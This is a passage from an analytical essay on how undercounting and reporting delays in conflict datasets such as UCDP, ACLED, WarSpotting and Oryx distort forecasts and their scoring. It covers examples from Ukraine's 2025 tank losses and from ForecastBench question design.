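| 10% / 90% | 9% | 0.07 | 82% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 85% / 90% | 77% | 0.47 | 0% | 0.12 | 0.51 |

One good source is enough to keep both models close to the truth, even if the other is very poor. When both sources are poor, the ordinary model estimates half the true effect, and its intervals never include the true value. The two-source model remains roughly right on average, and its intervals include the true value about 94% of the time. But its estimates have a spread of 0.51, so a single estimate could easily be near 0 or near 2, and in a badly covered war an analyst would mostly learn from the model how little the data can show. A correction that used only one merged source did far worse, with an average error of about 12.

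The table shows the model's best case, because its formula assumes that the two sources miss attacks independently of each other, an assumption that often fails in capture–recapture. The formula also assumes that neither source reports attacks that did not happen.

Forecasters need the separate reports to use such models. Cook and Weidmann argue in *Lost in Aggregation* that merging several reports into one event discards the variation between them, which analysts could have used to deal with measurement error. ACLED lists its sources for each event, so users can partly undo the merging, but they cannot recover how each source described the event.

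### Scenarios for p

Forecasters often have no usable second source or defensible prior for p, the share of events that get recorded. They can still state a range for p and show how the estimated total changes across it. If 50 events are recorded, the estimated total is 125 when p is 0.4 and about 71 when p is 0.7.

The range affects the trend as well as the level. Suppose a survey found that p was 0.80 in month one of the drifting example, and that it changed at a steady rate to an unknown value by month six. Every row has the same recorded counts, which fall from 80 to 50.

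| p in month six | True count in month one | True count in month six | Straight-line forecast of the true count in month twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 | 71 | 38 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 125 | 152 |

The same record is consistent with a war that is dying down, holding steady or escalating. Publishing only the middle row would hide this from readers, and publishing only the range from 38 to 152 would not explain why the results differ. Listing p beside each result lets readers with better local knowledge choose a row. If reporters confirm that they lost half their contacts in the province, for example, the top row becomes hard to defend.

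Scenarios come without probabilities, so they can't replace a prior when a user needs one number or a 90% interval, but they require no more knowledge than the forecaster has. A forecaster can easily get them wrong by choosing a convenient range. The limits should come from evidence about this war, such as an army's log or a comparison of lists, and should be wider for months with a blackout.

### UCDP's uncertainty draws as model input

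Vesco and colleagues also published software that draws random death tolls from the distribution they built from the UCDP coders' answers. A forecaster could use it to make 1,000 versions of the UCDP data, each with a different plausible toll for every event, fit the model to each version and pool the forecasts. The pooled interval would include some of the uncertainty in the data, which an ordinary interval leaves out.

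Their example covers Syria and Ethiopia in 2020–2022. They drew a death toll for every event in a government conflict, added the tolls up and repeated this 1,000 times. For Syria, the average total was almost 60% above UCDP's figure. For Ethiopia, it was close to UCDP's. There was roughly a 10% chance that UCDP's figure for Ethiopia was at least 10,000 deaths too low, and a similar chance that it was at least 10,000 too high.

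The method's result is a strange one to feed into a forecast, because it adds far more deaths to Syria than to Ethiopia, even though the coders regarded Syria as well covered in those years and Ethiopia as badly covered. The percentage correction shrinks as events get larger, and Syria's record consists of many small events, while a single entry of 75,340 deaths dominates Ethiopia's.

Drawing each event's toll separately also makes the totals look more certain than they are, because the errors partly cancel when the tolls are added. In a hypothetical country with 1,000 events, each uncertain by about 2 deaths, the total is uncertain by about 63 deaths if the errors are independent, but by about 2,000 if a shared cause, such as cautious coding, pushes every count the same way. Much of what the coders described, including UCDP's conservative rules, is a shared cause. A forecaster could allow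 for this by also drawing one common error for each country, but would have to guess its size.

### What the operating systems predict

Three public systems forecast conflict worldwide, and all of them start from UCDP or ACLED.

| System | What it forecasts | Record it uses |
|---|---|---|
| VIEWS | Battle deaths in conflicts that involve a government, for each month up to 36 months ahead | UCDP |
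| CAST | Number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each of the next six four-week periods | ACLED |
| Conflict Forecast | Chance of any deadly violence, chance of armed conflict, and deaths per head, over 3 and 12 months | UCDP's monthly candidate events |

VIEWS gives an expected number of deaths for each country, and for squares about 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East. It also gives the chance of at least 25 deaths in a country, or at least one in a square, in a given month. The current version, fatalities003, has been running since November 2025, according to VIEWS's *Model Directory*. According to VIEWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the team trains the models on final UCDP data from 1990 on, updates them with candidate events, and evaluates the forecasts against later final data.

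VIEWS's *Known issues* cites the Tigray war in Ethiopia as an example of an input data problem, because a media blackout made recorded deaths differ widely from actual deaths for several months. The page warns that such problems may affect predictions but describes no adjustment for them. It also lists a resolved bug in which some component models treated missing values as errors and dropped the countries concerned, when they should have read the values as zeroes. Reading missing values as zeroes keeps a country in the forecast, but if a blackout caused the gap, the model starts from a false record of peace.

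VIEWS forecasts are often low for another reason, which correcting the record would not fix. PRIO forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine for 2026, when UCDP had already recorded 59,600 for 2025. PRIO explains that the model allows for the possibility that the war ends, and that VIEWS tends to err on the conservative side. Anyone estimating the true toll would therefore have to adjust for the conservative forecast as well as for missing deaths. PRIO also says that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries of 2024. Undercounting distorts rankings less than totals, provided that no country's coverage is much worse than the others'.

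CAST makes forecasts for provinces, countries and the world, and ACLED updates them every week. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, CAST adds together the predictions of many small decision trees. Its main predictors are past ACLED counts and related measures, such as recent violence in neighbouring provinces and new peace agreements. It also uses data from other sources on population, infant mortality and political institutions.

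The model includes terms for the year, quarter and month, and a steady trend since 2018, to pick up influences that ACLED doesn't measure directly, including changes in its own sources. If a network of local partners grows for years, the trend term can capture that growth and project it forward. This helps to predict ACLED's future counts but overstates the rise in violence.

CAST's low and high scenarios come from its past errors. ACLED simulates how the model would have performed in earlier periods, subtracts the forecasts from the observed counts, and sets the range so that it would have covered a chosen share of the errors, such as 95%. The observed counts include only events ACLED recorded, so the range describes how far ACLED's count may differ from the forecast. If ACLED has always recorded half of the attacks in a province, the past errors are also half as large as they would be with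 complete records. The methodology describes no adjustment for missing events. The input data ends at the most recent Friday, before all the reports for the last few weeks have arrived. If the simulations use today's data for past months, which already includes late reports, they would make the model look more accurate than it was at the time.

Conflict Forecast combines past violence with newspaper text. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes how it sorts more than five million articles into 15 topics and uses each topic's share of a country's news as a predictor. UCDP lists only events, so Mueller, Rauh and Seimon enter a zero wherever it has none. A place from which no news gets out therefore looks the same in their data as a peaceful one.

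The system's targets are sensitive to such errors. "Any violence" requires only one death, and single killings are the events datasets miss most often. "Armed conflict" requires 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants, which is also one death in a country of two million. The system emphasizes predicting outbreaks in countries with no recent violence, and a country whose earlier killings went unrecorded will wrongly appear among them. The first killing recorded there may look like an outbreak when the only change was the arrival of a reporter.

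Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that news is biased where governments censor the media, but say that in earlier work this bias caused no obvious failure in predicting such outbreaks. This is some reassurance that the forecasts match recorded violence, but weaker evidence that they match actual violence, because UCDP also relies heavily on news reports. If censorship hides an outbreak from both the newspapers and UCDP, a forecast of peace counts as correct.

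### Evidence that correction improves forecasts

The clearest evidence comes from disease data. *A Bayesian Spatiotemporal Model to Estimate Disease Burden Using Hospital-Based Active Surveillance* (2026) tests a model of leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, on simulated data for an island where hospitals catch only some of the cases. Allowing for the missed cases greatly reduced the bias in the estimated rate, but an error of about −10% remained with only four participating hospitals and a vague prior. More informative priors reduced the bias and improved the scores for predicting the island-wide rate, which fits what Stoner and colleagues found with tuberculosis.

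Researchers running a simulation know the true rate and can build the prior around it. A conflict forecaster has to find a prior during a war, and a confident but wrong prior makes the result worse. The simulations therefore show that correction works when good outside information exists, which is usually missing for conflict data.

There is little evidence on whether correcting for undercounting makes conflict forecasts more accurate. Vesco and colleagues expect their draws to make forecasting systems more accurate, but their 2024 preprint doesn't test a forecast. Bagozzi and colleagues test how well a model recovers the effect of a predictor, not how well it predicts next month's attacks. The descriptions of VIEWS, CAST and Conflict Forecast report no comparison between corrected and uncorrected versions.

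A convincing test would need a war, such as Kosovo, with both an ordinary press-based record and a nearly complete one compiled afterwards. Researchers could fit one model to the press record and another to a corrected version, using only information available at the time, and compare both forecasts with the fuller record. The result would still be weak evidence about other wars, because the correction would have to work with a different press, army and pattern of blackouts.

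## Judging a forecast scored against the same record

People usually score a conflict forecast against the same dataset its model was trained on. A good score then shows that the model can predict what compilers will record, which may differ from what happens in the war. Many forecasts are never checked even against the later record.

### Five models and one list

Teagan fitted five models to WarSpotting's daily entries from February 2022 to early July 2025 and forecast Russian losses to the end of that year.

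| Model | How it works | Forecast for the second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | Predicts the next change from the last change and the last forecast error | 80–100 tanks a month in one passage, 63–65 in another |
| TCN | A neural network that looks at recent and distant days at once, through filters with ever wider gaps | About 100 tanks a month |
| XGBoost | Builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it | 3–5 tanks a day in one passage, 4–8 in another |
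| LSTM | A neural network that reads the series in order and carries a memory of earlier days | About 10 losses of all types a day, for 30 days |
| Prophet | Adds together a trend, repeating cycles and holiday effects | 15–20 losses of all types a day, slowly falling |

The two ARIMA figures, 63 and 100 tanks a month, describe the same forecast, but over six months they add up to 378 and 600 tanks. XGBoost's daily figures amount to between 90 and 240 tanks a month. Teagan also writes that the ARIMA model was trained on data up to May 2025 and from "August 2025 onward", but the dataset stops in early July, so it is unclear which months the training data covered.

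The usual way to test such models is to withhold the last few months of data, forecast those months and measure the error. Teagan sets out to evaluate the models' performance but does not report this error for any of them. The paper credits TCN and LSTM with stable, consistent forecasts, but a model that forecast 100 tank losses every month would also be stable, however many tanks were actually lost. The conclusion says that all the models forecast steady or falling losses, then that XGBoost forecasts a modest rise. Agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy anyway, because all five models were trained on the same list and would share its gaps.

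Teagan openly acknowledges those gaps, including the unfilmed losses in Russian-held territory and the extra attention that famous weapons get. Donetsk and Zaporizhzhia dominate the list because Ukrainian drones and local volunteers are most active there. Teagan warns that if Telegram closed pro-Ukrainian channels, the missing posts would appear in the models as falling losses. The models do not adjust for any of this, apart from one decision about June.

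### The month left out

Teagan removed June 2025 from the training data because its count looked incomplete, which he attributes to late uploads, a backlog in checking images and poorer visibility in some combat zones. Late uploads and backlogs are good reasons to distrust a recent count, though a nowcast would have kept some of its information. But poorer visibility doesn't justify removing the month, because Teagan was forecasting the list's count, and a month with less filming is still a valid observation of that count.

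In early August 2025, the analyst Richard Vereker counted the tanks in WarSpotting's records by month. Militarnyi published the numbers in *Russian Army Started Losing T-62 Tanks at Rising Rate*.

| 2025 | February | March | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Russian tank losses | 70 | 68 | 60 | 31 | 22 | 19 |

(Another passage of the same article has 19 for June and 25 for July.)

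The recorded count had already halved in May, a month Teagan kept. Leaving out June, the second month of the same decline, made the drop look like a single odd month. Even if the August count had contained only half of June's eventual entries, June would have ended at 44, well below the lowest tank forecast in the paper.

Teagan doesn't compare the models with a simple rule such as repeating the last count. Repeating May's count of 31 would have come much closer to July's count than any of the three tank models did. The paper is dated 10 September 2025, about a month after Vereker counted July's entries, so a first check was possible before publication.

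### What the lists showed later

Euromaidan Press' *Russia parked the tanks in 2025—and gained 30% more ground* describes WarSpotting's own review of 2025, which puts the turning point in late April or early May. Recorded vehicle losses then halved to fewer than eight a day, compared with an average of 16 in 2024, and stayed there until the end of December. If the review counts roughly the same equipment as Teagan did, the LSTM forecast of 10 a day was somewhat high and Prophet's forecast of 15–20 was about double the recorded figure.

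For tanks, Oryx gives a rougher check. Its list had 4,030 Russian tanks on 1 June 2025 and 4,440 on 24 August 2026, an increase of 410 in almost 15 months, or about 28 a month. Even if, implausibly, Russia had lost all 410 between July and December 2025, that would be only 68 a month, just above ARIMA's lower figure and far below the 100 that TCN forecast. WarSpotting keeps a separate list, but it is shorter, with 3,545 tanks in July 2025, so it is unlikely to have recorded many more losses in those six months.

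Revisions are unlikely to have made the forecasts accurate either. WarSpotting dates a loss by its earliest photo, so July's count can grow only when volunteers find more images from July. ACLED's first count for a week can nearly double with revision, but July's 19 tanks would have to more than triple to reach 63 and rise about fivefold to reach 100. Scoring the forecasts exactly would require WarSpotting's monthly tank counts for July to December, all downloaded on one stated date.

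### Why the recorded losses fell

The tank forecasts did not match the recorded losses, but whether they were also wrong about actual losses depends on why the recorded number fell. Russia may have sent fewer tanks forward, people may have filmed or published fewer of the hits, or the pictures may have come out later.

Much evidence supports the first explanation. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update, May 7, 2025* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Russian forces mainly used tanks as fire support for infantry and no longer to break through Ukrainian lines. IStories' *The Russian Army is Losing Way Less Equipment Now. What’s the Reason?* (2025) describes infantry attacking in groups of no more than six, because drones make any vehicle within ten kilometres of the front an easy target. Russia still took more ground in 2025 than in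 2024, about 4,300 square kilometres against 3,400 by Euromaidan Press' calculation, so the fighting hadn't declined along with the tank losses.

IStories also compared summers, using Oryx.

| Russian losses, June to August | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 252 | 274 | 268 | 83 |
| Other armoured vehicles | 411 | 468 | 619 | 189 |

The 83 is almost certainly the number of tanks that Oryx added that summer, regardless of when Russia lost them. IStories gives a total of 4,113 in early September, 83 more than the 4,030 that the U.S. Army article quotes for 1 June. Recorded losses of tanks and of other armour both fell by 69% from 2024, while IStories says that losses of other vehicles roughly halved. If a shortage of cameras had caused the whole decline, recorded truck losses should have fallen as far as tank losses. This is only weak evidence, since trucks and tanks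 are destroyed in different places.

Part of the decline may come from which vehicles Oryx counts. Russian troops increasingly rode to the front on motorcycles and in buggies and civilian cars, and Oryx leaves civilian vehicles out. When a squad loses a car instead of an armoured carrier, Oryx records one fewer loss, even if volunteers see every loss.

The autumn losses are better evidence that people had kept filming over the summer. Recorded losses of BMP infantry fighting vehicles tripled when Russia resumed mechanised assaults in early October, according to Trench Art's *The Fighting Vehicle Massacre!* (2025). If people had stopped filming, they would have had to start again in the same weeks that the assaults resumed.

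Ukraine's official claims of Russian tank losses also fell, from nearly 190 a month between January and late August 2025 to about 84 a month for the rest of the year. ArmyInform's *Enemy losses for the year* (2026) reports that the General Staff claimed 1,816 tanks for all of 2025. The General Staff's running total rose from 11,129 in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's losses in Ukraine as of August 25* (2025) to 11,481 in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's losses in Ukraine as of December 31* (2025). That is an increase of 352 tanks in a little over four months, which leaves 1,464 for the earlier part of the year.

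A fall of more than half in an army's own claims is hard to explain by publicity, because an army has no obvious reason to understate its successes. It is also hard to explain by unpublished footage, because a unit can report a hit to headquarters without posting the video. The claims aren't fully independent of the list, though. If Ukrainian units spotted fewer Russian tanks with their drones, they would both claim and film fewer hits.

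The claims also set a rough ceiling for the forecasts, because they include damaged tanks and, according to the U.S. Army article, can count a tank twice if Russia repairs it and sends it back. TCN forecast about 100 recorded tanks a month, more than the monthly rate of hits the Ukrainian army claimed in the last four months of the year. The forecast could match actual losses only if the General Staff had undercounted its own kills.

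Depot images are limited evidence about the decline. In June 2025 an open-source analyst known as Jonpy99 counted the vehicles at Russian storage bases from satellite pictures and found 46% of the pre-war number of tanks, not all of them usable. The count is a valuable independent source because satellites can photograph a depot whether or not anyone films the front. It shows that Russia had a reason to be careful with tanks. But a single count gives no rate of withdrawal, and depots would empty whether Russia was replacing heavy unseen losses or building up a reserve. Analysts disagree about how far shortage explains the change. Ukraine's defence ministry blames depleted stocks, while Euromaidan Press argues that Russia still has many thousands of vehicles and gave up armoured assaults because infantry did better.

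So most of the 2025 decline was probably real, but the winter that followed is less clear. Vereker counted 14 Russian tank losses in January 2026 and 5 in February, according to online.ua's *The era of Russian tanks is finally coming to an end*. He said he didn't know why, but suggested a mix of new tactics and fewer photos as attention moved to Iran. The strikes on Iran began only on 28 February, so they can't have kept people from photographing tanks in January, though they may have slowed the volunteers who were still entering January's pictures.

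The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Hitting the enemy* gives 138 tanks for May 2025 and 137 for January 2026, so January can also be used to compare the claims with the record when the claims were nearly level.

| | May 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed by Ukraine | 138 | 137 |
| Recorded, by Vereker's count | 31 | 14 |
| Recorded as a share of claimed | 22% | 10% |

If the claims were equally inflated in both months, the detection share fell by more than half. The same gap could also arise if more of January's claimed hits left tanks damaged but repairable, or from timing, since Vereker probably counted January's losses a month or so sooner after the fact than May's. A forecaster starting from January's 14 would need to settle what caused the gap before calling 14 a low level of losses.

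### A good score for a bad forecast

Teagan's forecasts missed the record, so their scores will mislead nobody. A model that matches the record closely but is badly wrong about the war is more dangerous. Suppose a country has three districts, one of which is closed to outsiders. Model A was trained on the press record, while Model B somehow predicts the true numbers.

| District | True attacks | Recorded attacks | Model A | Model B |
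|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 40 | 36 | 36 | 40 |
| Market towns | 60 | 42 | 42 | 60 |
| Closed valley | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total error against the record | | | 0 | 122 |
| Total error against the truth | | | 122 | 0 |

Model A would get a perfect score against the press record, and an aid agency that trusted it would send nothing to the valley. Testing the models on months left out of training wouldn't help, because the valley's count is zero in both the training and test months.

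Changes in coverage over time can also make the worse forecast score better. Suppose an offensive doubles true attacks from 100 to 200 while a phone blackout cuts the recorded number from 50 to 40. A forecaster who expected no offensive and predicted 50 recorded attacks is off by 10. One who foresaw the offensive and predicted 100 is off by 60.

A better scoring formula can't correct for undercounting, because it only compares the forecast with the recorded outcome. It helps to score districts open to reporters separately from closed ones, so that easy zeros in places that produce no reports don't raise the average. It also helps to check a sample of forecasts against a source with different gaps, such as satellite damage data or a later survey. A model that does well on the press record and badly on the survey predicts reported events rather than those the survey found.

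### One forecast, two scores

Even if everyone agrees to score against the record, they still have to choose which dated version of it to use. In the weekly downloads that Razakason and colleagues saved, ACLED listed 445 events in Africa for the week of 17 June 2024 as of 30 June and 870 as of 24 December. A forecast that ACLED would list more than 700 events for that week is therefore false against the first version and true against the second.

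The Brier score, a common measure for yes-or-no forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave the statement a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on the June file and (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on the December file.

| Probability given | Score on the 30 June file | Score on the 24 December file |
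|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The ranking of the forecasters reverses, although neither their forecasts nor the events of that week in June have changed. Scoring against the early file also penalizes anyone who corrected for late reports. On 30 June, a perfect nowcast of 870 is off by 425, while a guess of 450 from a forecaster unaware of reporting delays is off by 5.

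The version of the file matters here because 700 lies between the two counts. For a threshold of 400 or 900, both files give the same answer. Someone writing a question can check how much the counts for earlier weeks grew and whether the threshold falls inside that range. Moving the threshold outside the range makes the answer safer but often makes the question too easy to be useful, so it is usually better to specify the date of the file.

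### Writing a question that has one answer

A forecaster who knows which version of the file will settle the question can forecast honestly under either, with perhaps 5% for the June file and 90% for the December one. But "Will there be more than 700 conflict events in Africa that week?" has no single answer, because the count depends on when the file was downloaded. Naming the file and the download date removes the ambiguity, as in "Will ACLED's Africa file, as downloaded on 24 December 2024, contain more than 700 events dated 17 to 23 June 2024?"

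A question on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, about deaths in Africa in 2026 comes close to this. It specifies ACLED's aggregated Africa file, the column to add up, and the weeks beginning 3 January through 26 December, and it includes every type of event. The resolver will open the file no earlier than 12 January 2027, eleven days after the last week ends.

The phrase "no sooner than" allows the count to be taken on 12 January or on 12 March, and ACLED will have added deaths in between. For reference, the question also gives the 68,201 deaths that ACLED reported for the comparable weeks of 2024. ACLED had much longer to complete that total than it will have for the end of 2026, so a forecaster who expects 2026 to be as deadly as 2024 should forecast a lower number.

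An older question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will ACLED record 10,000 or more fatalities due to battles in Yemen* (2023), covered deaths during 2023. It lists every filter to set on ACLED's dashboard but gives no date for reading it. The question closed on 1 January 2024, and the site resolved it as "no" on 16 January. The missing date probably didn't matter, because the final crowd forecast was 1%. If the count had been near the threshold, late reports added in those two weeks could have changed the answer.

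For image-based lists, the question writer also has to specify whether "lost in July" refers to the date of the earliest photo of the loss or the date it was added to the list. Oryx revises old entries, and its page has already hit a size limit once, so a careful writer names an archived copy and specifies what happens if the page moves or splits.

Scoring a forecast soon after the period ends gives a quick answer, but the score depends heavily on how fast the compilers work. Waiting six months gives a fuller record, but by then the forecaster may have forgotten the question. One option is to score twice, say four weeks and six months after the period ends, and publish both scores. If two forecasters swap places between the two dates, reporting delays determined the first ranking.

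### How ForecastBench uses ACLED

ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark that compares AI forecasters with people, including superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. Its software generates questions every night from prediction markets and datasets. ACLED supplied 3,220 of the 6,435 questions in the original bank, but question sets draw equally on every source, so only about one question in nine in each set concerned ACLED.

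The ACLED questions follow two templates, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) illustrates with examples from November 2025. The first example is whether Sri Lanka will have more protests in the 30 days before a given date than in an average 30 days of the previous 360. The second is whether deaths in Finland over 30 days will be more than ten times the sum of the earlier average and one.

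Both templates compare a country with its own past, so a steady detection share does little harm. In the first one it cancels out. In the second it almost does. If A is the true average number of deaths, X the true number in the new period and p the unchanging detection share, the answer is "yes" when

pX > 10 × (1 + pA), or X > 10A + 10/p

For a country with no earlier deaths and complete reporting, it takes more than 10 deaths. If only 10% of deaths are recorded, it takes more than 100. A change in the detection share p is a bigger problem, because a new local partner could turn the first template's answer to "yes" even if there were no more protests than before.

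Reporting delays matter most at the shortest horizon. Forecasters answer the same question for several dates, the first seven days ahead. In the Sri Lankan example, the baseline ends just before 9 November and the first forecast is for 16 November. The 30 days before 16 November start on 17 October, so 23 of them are already over when forecasters answer. They mostly have to estimate what ACLED will show for those 23 days. The AI agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* had no access to ACLED's data and relied on web searches.

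ForecastBench resolves dataset questions to the latest available data and keeps updating the result. Karger and colleagues say all questions ultimately resolve to "ground truth", which for ACLED means the newest version of the record. The advantage is that the answer moves towards the fullest record ACLED will have, but a score is never quite final because ACLED keeps revising old events.

Late entries can also tilt recent answers towards "no". Suppose a country has a steady 100 protests every 30 days, and ACLED has entered 70 of the latest 100 when the question first resolves. That is well below the earlier average of about 100, so the answer is "no". Once the other 30 are entered, the two numbers are about equal and the answer could go either way. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance scores 0.04 at first and, if the answer flips, 0.64 later. Forecasters who answered the same question can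 still be compared fairly, because they are all scored against the same file. Comparing a model's score from last month with a human score from last year is less fair, since ACLED has had a year to add missing events to last year's record and only a few weeks to add them to last month's.

How much this affects the leaderboard depends on which questions have resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons and towards dataset questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out the benchmark's limits, but the point follows from the benchmark's design, because seven-day questions resolve first.

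AI forecasters have improved quickly on these questions. In the 2024 results, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.118 on dataset questions and the best-ranked model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 0.138. By May 2026 AI systems had matched the superforecasters on them, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. The institute adds that AI may have an advantage on these questions because they largely require looking up data and establishing base rates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) argues that questions built from rigid templates like these test performance on a few specific time series more than general forecasting judgement. ACLED's series also has gaps, so a model that learns how ACLED's partners report can score well without knowing anything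 new about the violence.

### Questions to ask about any such forecast

- Is it a forecast of recorded events or of everything that happened?
- Which dataset will decide the outcome, and on what date will someone download it?
- Did the forecaster test the model on months it hadn't seen, using the data as they stood at the time?
- Does it beat simply repeating the last count?
- Which months or places did the forecaster leave out, and does the forecast change when they go back in?
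- How much do counts of this age usually grow?
- Where the record shows zero, could anyone there have reported an attack?
- Did any source with different gaps move in the same direction?
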